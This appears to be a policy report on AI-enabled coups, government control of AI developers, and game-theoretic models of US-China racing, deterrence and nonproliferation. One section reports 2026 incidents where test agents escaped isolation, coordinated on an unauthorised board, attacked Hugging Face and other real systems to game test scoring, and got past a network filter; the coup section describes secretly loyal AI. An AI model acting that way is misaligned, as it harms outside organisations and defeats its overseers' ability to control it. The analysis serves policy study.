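*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could let a very small group take over a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out decrees, and plots fail when enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, the group might not need anyone else's agreement.

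They identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state could insist that military or government AI systems obey him, instead of the law or the constitution. He would then have a force that never questioned an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helped to train a system could make it serve him while it appeared to serve everyone. AI systems that help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on, so it might spread through an army before anyone found it.
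- **Exclusive access.** A few people inside a company or a government could have the use of AI far better than anyone else's. They could put it to work on planning, hacking, propaganda and weapons design while the institutions meant to check them relied on weaker systems.

With these advantages, a leader could turn the military's machines against the government or build a new force that answered only to him. He could also stay in office legally and dismantle the checks on his power one at a time.

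No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Both uses would help a leader who wanted to depend on fewer people, but that does not show that any official wanted them for this purpose. Trump's view of what keeps AI safe is more suggestive. When Douthat remarked that China has the guardrail of a totalitarian state, where "whatever Xi says goes", Trump replied, "With me, it's pretty strong, but it's not quite that strong."

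The best reason for hope here is that other people in the state also want to keep their power. Judges, members of Congress and generals would all lose influence to a president with a private army of machines, so they have the same motive to stop him that he has to stop a company from taking power. A president who feared that the Pentagon's AI had been secretly designed to obey a company executive would also have good reason to inspect the developers. But a leader's rivals can act only if they know what he is building, and a secret government project would make that hard to find out. A would-be autocrat would also want AI that obeyed him, so he might pay for research on controlling it while demanding ever stronger systems, and he would be reluctant to let a foreign government check them.

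Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues against both outright public ownership and softer forms such as government shareholdings or profit-sharing "partnerships". Senior officials had reportedly held preliminary talks about such arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the largest AI companies.

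Thierer objects that under government control, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, so fewer new ideas would reach the market, and companies would then compete for political favour. He recalls that Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to run the federal airline regulator, found it so captured by the airlines that he helped to abolish it. Thierer also expects government control to weaken the United States against China, because American strength comes from private investment and experiment. Finally, he sees a threat to free speech. The R Street Institute essay notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with a similar hold over an AI company could influence what its models tell the public.

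If Thierer is right that public ownership would make AI development stagnate, a government takeover would unintentionally slow it. A president who believed him and feared China would therefore leave the companies alone. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that Thierer exaggerates, at least for a project with a single clear goal and almost unlimited money. He also argues mainly against government ownership and command. He accepts taxes and generally applicable regulations, though he would object to many of the licensing rules that safety advocates want. *AI-Enabled Coups* supports his fear of concentrated power but not his trust in the market, since a company's leaders could also carry out a coup.

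### A company may not control its own agents

Government control over AI usually works through people. An official gives an order to an executive, who passes it to engineers, who change the system. In 2026, several companies found that their AI agents had done things nobody in that chain had ordered.

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. The agents mainly seemed to be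 trying to understand how the test was scored. They broke into another company to get a good test result, and showed no sign of seeking power.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July. For about a week, even an official with complete authority over OpenAI would have been giving orders to people who did not know what their systems had done.

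Other cases took longer to emerge. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, starting in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's agents also hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer, the Associated Press reported.

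| Incident | When it happened | When it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government sites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent gets past a network filter and questions an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September |

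No US law required the government to test these systems before the companies ran them internally, so it depended largely on what the companies discovered and chose to report. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in early September, about seven weeks after the company disclosed it. The administration's main public response was the voluntary White House accord. Nationalising OpenAI would only have transferred the same agents to a ministry.

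These incidents are arguably less alarming than they first appear. Several took place in tests of hacking ability, where the developers had set the models to attack something and the agents went beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI also contained its agents once it had identified them. It stopped the training run in which an agent got past the filter on 20 September, then said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. Authority over the company was enough to stop the agents once people knew what was happening. That is reassuring only as long as companies can discover such behaviour before it does lasting harm and the agents cannot prevent their makers from stopping them.

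The incidents may also support the optimistic argument, because they warned officials early and did fairly little harm. But they changed the companies' behaviour more than the US government's. Two months after OpenAI's disclosure about government sites, the US government still had no binding limit on training.

### Which country is more exposed

American officials worry about losing their lead to China, while Beijing has tended to loosen its controls on AI when it felt that China was behind. The two governments may therefore rarely feel secure enough to slow down at the same time.

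Dependence on AI companies is mainly a problem for the US government. Chinese firms cannot pay for election campaigns, and the Chinese Communist Party has shown that it will accept large losses to keep them obedient. The Party still needs AI for economic growth, so it might hesitate to slow the whole industry, but no Chinese executive could openly resist an order to do so.

A gradual loss of power could happen in either country, and China may have fewer defences against it. American voters can still remove a government that neglects them. Chinese citizens have influence mainly because the state needs their work, taxes and military service, and AI could reduce those needs. Censors also remove some of the complaints that might alert the leadership.

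A leader who wanted to use AI to escape checks from other institutions would have more to overcome in the United States, where courts and Congress can still stop a president. In China, the courts and the legislature already answer to the Party, so the remaining checks on the leader come from the Party elite and the army. Those checks are less visible, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether AI was weakening them.

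Runaway agents affect both countries in much the same way. China's Kimi K3 also escaped from a test in the summer of 2026, and neither government requires developers to get approval before running a powerful model internally. The Party's greater authority over its companies helps it little, because an agent that ignores its developer's instructions will not follow the Party's either.

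## When two governments' separate interests lead to restraint

American and Chinese leaders both have reasons to fear advanced AI and reasons to speed up its development, and each government's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show how much a government must fear its own developers before it will restrain them, and whether it also needs a promise from its rival. The two-state model below is original to this report and uses invented numbers to illustrate how these fears and expectations interact. It does not estimate any real danger.

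### A model of two governments

Two governments each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain their developers or race. If both restrain, each gets 0. Four things can change that result:

- A government that races while its rival holds back gains an advantage worth G.
- A government that holds back while its rival races loses F. If both race, neither gets ahead, so neither G nor F applies.
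- Each racing programme has an independent chance p of a loss of control, which costs both states C, whichever of them built the system.
- Each racing programme also has a chance q of letting a developer displace its own government. This costs that state D and does not hurt the rival.

A government's interest in retaining power against its own companies is therefore the term qD.

If the rival restrains, a government gets 0 by holding back and G − pC − qD by racing. It races if

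G > pC + qD.

If the rival races, a government that holds back gets −F − pC, because the rival's system may still escape control. If it races as well, the chance that at least one of the two programmes loses control is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², so it gets −(2p − p²)C − qD. Comparing the two results, it races if

F > p(1 − p)C + qD.

The factor 1 − p is there because a second programme adds to the danger only if the first has not already caused the disaster.

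Now let G = 10, F = 20, C = 100, D = 80 and p = 0.05. A loss of control is ten times as bad as winning alone is good, but each programme has only a 5% chance of causing it. The table gives one government's expected result for three values of q.

| What happens | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 5 | −3 | −11 |
| Both race | −9.75 | −17.75 | −25.75 |
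| It restrains alone | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Its best choice | Race | Do what the rival does | Restrain |

When q is 0, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −9.75, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines as a game where defecting is always the better choice even though both players prefer mutual cooperation. A promise not to race would do little to restrain either side, because each would gain 5 by breaking it while the other kept it.

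When q is 0.1, racing is no longer the better choice against a restrained rival, since 10 is less than 13, but it still is against a racing rival, since 20 is more than 12.75. Each government therefore holds back only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Both governments want mutual restraint and need only enough confidence in each other to choose it. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 71 per cent likely to do so. If it feared its own developers more, so that q were 0.15, a likelihood of 32 per cent would be enough.

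With q at 20 per cent, each government holds back regardless of what the other does, so no treaty is needed. This fits Tegmark's prediction that both countries will adopt safety standards for their own reasons. But the margin is small, because if the other government races, a government gets −25 by holding back and −25.75 by racing. Holding back becomes the better choice regardless of what the other does only when q reaches about 19 per cent. Between about 6 and 19 per cent, the governments are in an assurance game, in which an agreement can change what they do and each has a reason to keep it.

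In all three columns, each government is better off when the other restrains. It gains 25 from the other's restraint if it is also holding back and 14.75 if it is racing. The sixth step of the optimistic argument is therefore true even in the prisoner's dilemma, where agreement is hardest, so it isn't enough to show that agreement becomes easier, which is the seventh step. Agreement becomes easier when a government also has something to fear from its own programme.

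The same result gives each side a reason to distrust the other's warnings. A government that intends to race still wants its rival to hold back, so it has an incentive to convince the rival that AI is dangerous. The Chinese newspapers that dismissed American calls for a slowdown as a ploy therefore had some reason to be suspicious.

### How a takeover can bring back the race

If a government fears its developers, it can take them over. Suppose q is 0.2 and the government replaces the developers' managers with loyal officials, which lowers q to 0. The engineers still don't know how to make the system safe, so p stays at 0.05. The government moves from the right-hand column of the table to the left, and its payoff from racing alone rises from −11 to 5.

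If both governments do this, each ends up at −9.75 instead of 0. Their power over their companies makes them both worse off because it removes the danger that had been holding them back. In this model, a government's wish to keep power leads to restraint only as long as taking control isn't an easier way to keep it.

The evidence from both countries fits this part of the model well. Measures such as China's crackdown on its technology companies and the Pentagon's action against Anthropic lower q but leave p unchanged.

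After a takeover, a government's only remaining reason for restraint is the fear that AI will be uncontrollable. If q is 0 and the other numbers are unchanged, p must exceed 10 per cent for the two governments to be in an assurance game, and about 28 per cent for them to choose restraint unconditionally.

In practice, a takeover could lower p by making a delay easier to order. It could also reduce G by making the programme less efficient, as Thierer expects of public ownership. It might not reduce q to 0, because a general or minister who ran the project could become as dangerous to the head of government as a chief executive would be. The race returns only if a government believes it has dealt with the danger to its own position, but officials who have just installed their own people are likely to believe that.

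### Different countries and mistaken leaders

The two governments may put q at different values, and one government's fear of its companies is not enough to produce mutual restraint if the other has no such fear. Suppose that Washington puts q at 0.1 and Beijing puts it at 0. Beijing races whatever Washington does. Washington expects this and races too, getting −17.75, even though it would have held back if Beijing had. If Washington put q at 0.2 instead, it would hold back alone and get −25, while Beijing would get 5.

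The term qD could be small for both governments, but for different reasons. In China, q is low because the companies already obey the government. In the United States, D may be low for a president who expects to leave office before any company could challenge the state.

A lead can make restraint more likely. If Washington is far enough ahead that its loss from holding back alone is 12 instead of 20, then at q = 0.1 it holds back whatever Beijing does, because 12 is less than 12.75. Beijing would then follow if it also put q at 0.1. Amodei hopes to achieve roughly this by denying China chips, but it depends on Beijing having a fear of its own. If Beijing put q at 0, it would use the pause to catch up.

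Leaders act on what they believe, so small errors can change the outcome. In the assurance game with q at 0.1, one leader might believe that the chance of losing control is 1 per cent when it is really 5. He would then put the total danger of racing at 9, less than the prize of 10, and race even against a restrained rival. The other leader, despite having judged everything correctly, would have to race in response. A president who thinks that the danger is "not nearly as real" as people say could therefore undo an agreement that would benefit both countries. Leaders who judge the danger correctly can also misjudge each other. If each thinks that the other is unafraid, each expects a race and starts one, and the other's racing then seems to confirm his belief.

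### What happens when developers race to be first

Much of this literature builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models research teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

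A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 1, the team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the model, when two teams have full enmity, μ equals 1 and no one knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. The risk also falls as μ rises, because teams have less reason to cut corners when skill decides the race.

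Less intuitively, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. When the leading team sees a close rival, it knows it must cut its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates diplomacy, because governments in an assurance game need information about each other. They can reduce this problem by sharing evidence that each is keeping its promises without revealing how close either is to superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

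The result about the number of teams gives some support to government takeovers. A state that merged five domestic projects into one would remove some of the pressure to cut corners on safety, and the paper recommends encouraging groups to merge. But the foreign rival would still be competing. The model also leaves out governments that the teams might displace, so it can't be used to test whether rulers' fear of their own developers leads to restraint.

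### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, it accepts two of their assumptions: that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. From these assumptions it derives three dangers for a country that races.

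The first is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because if China can spy on the project, it can steal the results and keep up, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack. Beijing might also hold off because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that either side would risk losing if it spent time on safety.

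Another risk is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in ability, because with gradual progress rivals would catch up or intervene. That jump would also leave engineers the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they claim that people should worry about it more if they expect a decisive advantage.

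The last danger is close to the term qD. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower the country that built it, so the few people who controlled it could carry out a coup. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman think an American victory would probably not preserve liberal democracy. Beijing has no liberal democracy to lose, though Party leaders would still fear being displaced. A president who expects to be one of the few people in control might see the concentration of power as a benefit of winning.

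They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they expect others to. Their payoff table does not match this description. When one state cooperates and the other defects, the table gives the cooperator 2 and the defector 0, so cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other state did. The argument in the text requires these two numbers to be swapped.

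A more important question is why a state would not want to race alone. In the two-state model's terms, Katzke and Futerman set G close to zero. They assume that states want security rather than dominance, so a state whose rival holds back has no reason to accept even a modest risk of disaster. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests a larger G, and a large enough G turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a state that tried to race alone would provoke an attack long before it gained anything from winning. In that case, restraint depends heavily on the rival's willingness to use force.

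They concede that fear of a rival can be strong. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it, because it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

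### Restraint under threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no government will dare to try to build superintelligence, because each knows that its rivals would sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to see a rival's project as a threat to its own survival, whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying data centres.

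They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The other two parts of their strategy are to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips from spreading, and to stay competitive so that no other country reaches superintelligence first.

The threat of sabotage can lead to restraint even if a government does not fear its own companies. In the prisoner's dilemma in the left-hand column, racing alone is worth 5. If the rival has an even chance of wrecking the project first, the expected benefit and danger both halve, and racing alone is still worth 2.5. The threat works only if the government would also lose more than 5 if its project were wrecked, through destroyed equipment or a wider conflict. Sabotage that does enough damage to deter a government is therefore hard to keep mild enough to avoid a war.

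RAND researchers responded to the proposal within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They do not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack could also prevent it. Worst of all, in their view, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

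Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer some of this in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The RAND researchers had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state threatening to stop it is defending itself. They add that military cyber units already routinely prepare attacks on their rivals' technology. This makes some sabotage likely whether or not anyone adopts it as a doctrine, but it does not show that such attacks could stop a well-defended project, or that a government under attack would know when to back down.

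The objection about intelligence gathering seems the hardest to answer. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that watching a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder than the proposal assumes. Katzke and Futerman think that a large project would be nearly impossible to hide, because satellites can see its data centres. But satellites can't show how capable the model inside is, and deterrence has to respond to capability. The US and Chinese governments would have less access to each other's projects than OpenAI had to its own agents, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI took a week to discover what those agents had done.

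In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more sympathetic to deterrence because it would make both countries slow down. But they think it would probably delay progress rather than halt it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. They also point out that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left. Good security against spies and thieves, which a government wants for other reasons, would therefore make deterrence more dangerous.

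In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford describes the choice Washington would face if Beijing really preferred a fight to American domination. The United States could keep racing and risk strikes on its data centres, or it could negotiate a slower pace with China. It would negotiate if it judged war to be worse than giving up some AI development. So even when the threat of sabotage works as intended, it may lead to talks about restraint, and the two governments would still need some way to trust each other.

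Mazarr doubts there will be a single moment when one country seizes a monopoly. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others, such as biology. He therefore wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to invest in intelligence, defences and their own AI. These measures would reduce the fear of falling behind without requiring either country to slow down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise aim neither to win the race nor to limit its pace. RAND's critics of MAIM mainly want to prevent a war between the two countries, which they could achieve while both kept racing.

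Misjudgement could cause an attack even if nobody adopts MAIM as a policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that each government's belief that the other is ahead may be what matters. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might take action it otherwise would not against Taiwan, where factories make those companies' most advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also concludes that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The two-state model does not include these risks. Adding them would lower the value of racing, but only for leaders who took them into account.

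### Newer models of the choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two countries. The first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that develops carefully while its rival hurries has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either country hurries, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and otherwise an assurance game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 16.

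Neither country in this model ever restrains itself unconditionally, because the model assumes that once one country hurries, both suffer the full harm, so the other avoids none of it by being careful. In the two-state model above, a second racing programme adds a second chance of disaster and puts its own government at risk from a developer, so restraint can be the better choice even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the answers could change if two hurried programmes were more dangerous than one. Whether the RAND result is a reason to doubt Tegmark's forecast therefore depends on whether a second programme adds to these risks.

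In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to rush in every later round if the other cheats, which may keep both careful even in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It weakens as AGI comes closer, since a country that expects to win in the next round has little to fear from later punishment. By this reasoning, governments should find it easier to start cooperating before they believe AGI is near. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), analyzes a series of games and finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

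The fullest recent model is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In the model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and winning the race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of a safe victory.

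The combinations produce four "worlds". Three match the columns of the table above: both race ("Preemption"), both would pause if they trusted each other ("Trust"), or both pause regardless ("Safe Harmony"). In the fourth, "Subversion", the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. This resembles a case in which Washington holds back but Beijing has no fear of its own.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that the Trust world begins when losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Unconditional pausing begins at about 8.9 times. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, those thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that believed superintelligence might destroy it would easily pass the first threshold but might not reach the second,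 so trust decides the outcome across most of the plausible range.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and official actions from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Trump's statements in 2026 are evidence against this claim, while the detailed warnings in China's safety framework give it some support. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a reason to treat the forecast with more caution than the algebra.

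Their model also leaves out the motive that the optimistic argument depends on. It treats each country as a single actor, and they mention the struggle for power inside a country only in their list of limitations. They note there that an American party trying to keep the presidency may favour short-term decisions that go against the country's long-term interest. To stay in power, a ruler with an election two years away may need growth, investment and the appearance of beating China.

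## Keeping advanced AI from non-state actors and other countries

American and Chinese leaders might agree that nobody else should have the most dangerous AI systems, even if they cannot agree to slow down AI development. Terrorists and criminal gangs threaten both governments, and neither would want a third country to have superintelligence. Keeping these systems from others also requires less of each side than slowing down does, since neither has to hold back its own research or trust the other to do so.

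### Bessent's protocol

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a plan of this kind in a CNBC interview on 14 May 2026, during Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing. He said the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". According to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026), they would set up a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". A non-state actor is any person or group that is not a government, which can include companies, but Bessent was not worried about the developers, since he called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "very good partners". His proposal showed no sign of the fear of private power that Thompson and Smith expect states to have.

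The immediate worry was hacking. *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, links the talks to Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the financial system, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed their software. The report does not mention biological weapons, the other danger people usually raise when they discuss terrorists and AI.

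Bessent thought Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead, and he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading. He said Washington would write "US best practices, US values" into the rules and "then roll those out to the world". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had also been in Beijing. At the end of May he told The Daily Signal (*Hegseth*, 2026) that there was a "competing tension" between wanting guardrails and wanting to keep the United States' advantage.

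Bessent's later remarks suggest that he would probably give up a safeguard against terrorists if it also reduced the United States' lead over China. In June he called China's getting ahead the biggest AI risk for America, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." These remarks don't contradict the May proposal, because a government can keep terrorists from using its models while still racing China.

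Members of Congress disagreed about the talks, though not along party lines. Semafor found that even those who saw value in talks were wary of trusting China, while others thought talks could backfire. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted to see the details.

### How two rivals kept nuclear weapons scarce

The United States and the Soviet Union made a bargain of this kind. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970, when each had thousands of warheads for use against the other. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members gave up the right to acquire any, and in return the five promised to help them with peaceful nuclear technology and eventually to disarm.

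The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) ranks it among the most effective arms control arrangements in history. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

Scholars have usually explained the NPT either as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else or as a grand bargain that most countries accepted because it suited them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), use a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both. Most countries preferred a world with few nuclear powers and would forgo nuclear weapons if their neighbours did. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and others might have followed if they had got it, so someone had to coerce those few. Coercion takes so much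 effort and so many resources that the superpowers could manage it only because most countries complied without it.

The two superpowers also had to act together. If one disciplined its clients alone, it would bear the whole burden, and its rival could exploit the quarrel, for instance by befriending the offended country. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated to the disadvantage of other states.

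Both superpowers used rewards and threats to get some of their client states to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States offered its allies protection in place of their own nuclear weapons, stationed American nuclear bombs on their territory and certified their pilots to deliver them. According to Chatham House, American pressure was decisive in stopping South Korea and Taiwan when they tried to build nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s.

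Coe and Vaynman support the theory with archival documents on how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and with data on how they reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. They find that the superpowers pressed non-nuclear states to accept the treaty, responded together to suspicious activity, and did not support countries that wanted the bomb. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

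The collusion was slow to begin. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after France and China became much more difficult allies once they had, or were close to having, their own bombs. On this account, rivals stop helping their friends acquire a dangerous technology only after doing so has begun to cause the rivals trouble.

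The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews by several scholars. He thinks the superpowers came to terms mainly because the Soviet Union had become able to devastate the United States, which left each vulnerable to the other. Moscow's chief concern was West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that the treaty was directed against the Germans, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. West Germany had already signed when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Moscow did not criticise the test because a nuclear India could help balance China.

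The Americans made exceptions too. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Nuti concludes that both superpowers enforced non-proliferation only when they had no more urgent concern.

Other scholars give American pressure most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, Washington might be able to keep AI from third parties without Beijing's help. In a later H-Diplo/ISSF forum, Coe objects that one such account, by Nicholas Miller, neglects the Soviet role. His objection is even stronger for AI, because China already has its own frontier developers and could supply any country that Washington refused.

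Whether Beijing would want to collude is uncertain. Julia Macdonald, reviewing Coe and Vaynman in 2017, asked whether a rising China would be as willing to collude as the Soviet Union was, and noted that their theory was built for a world with two superpowers. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers form a cartel, and that suppliers find it harder to cooperate as great-power competition intensifies. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that such competition is already eroding the nuclear regime.

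The NPT also did not slow the nuclear buildup of the two governments that enforced it. The Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than a decade after the treaty came into force. Two rivals can therefore share a strong interest in denying a weapon to others while building as many as they want. The optimistic argument depends on the United States and China restraining their own developers, which the nuclear precedent does not support.

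### Why AI is harder to keep scarce

A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but it can get a trained AI model by copying a file. Governments also have a consumer market to protect in AI, which they never had with nuclear weapons, because AI developers earn their money by letting as many customers as possible use their models.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, and for most of the Cold War only states could build a bomb. Someone who wants to misuse AI, however, may need only an account with a developer or a downloaded model. Governments can deny such people access only by requiring developers to check their customers, add safeguards, protect their models from theft and sometimes delay a release. Although meant to exclude outsiders, these measures also restrain how companies release models, but they do not stop companies from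 training stronger models in secret.

Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to plutonium because they are scarce, few factories can make the best ones, and a developer needs many of them to train a frontier model. But the United States uses its control over chips mainly against China. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI depends on chips in which America has a substantial lead, so it was very important that other countries did not get them. The NPT did not require the Soviet Union to give up its own uranium or bombs, whereas China would be joining a cartel with a country that was trying to deny it advanced chips.

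American policy is not entirely consistent on this. Reuters reported during the May summit that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. China is also building an alternative supply. In July, Huawei showed a system in Shanghai that links many of its own chips to train large models, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia has told investors that its exclusion from China helped competitors attract more customers and software developers. If Huawei eventually sells such systems abroad in large numbers, the two governments will have to act together to keep chips from a third country. That would make Beijing a more valuable partner, but Gheorghe's work on nuclear suppliers suggests it would also make agreement harder, because the two countries would be competing for the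 same buyers.

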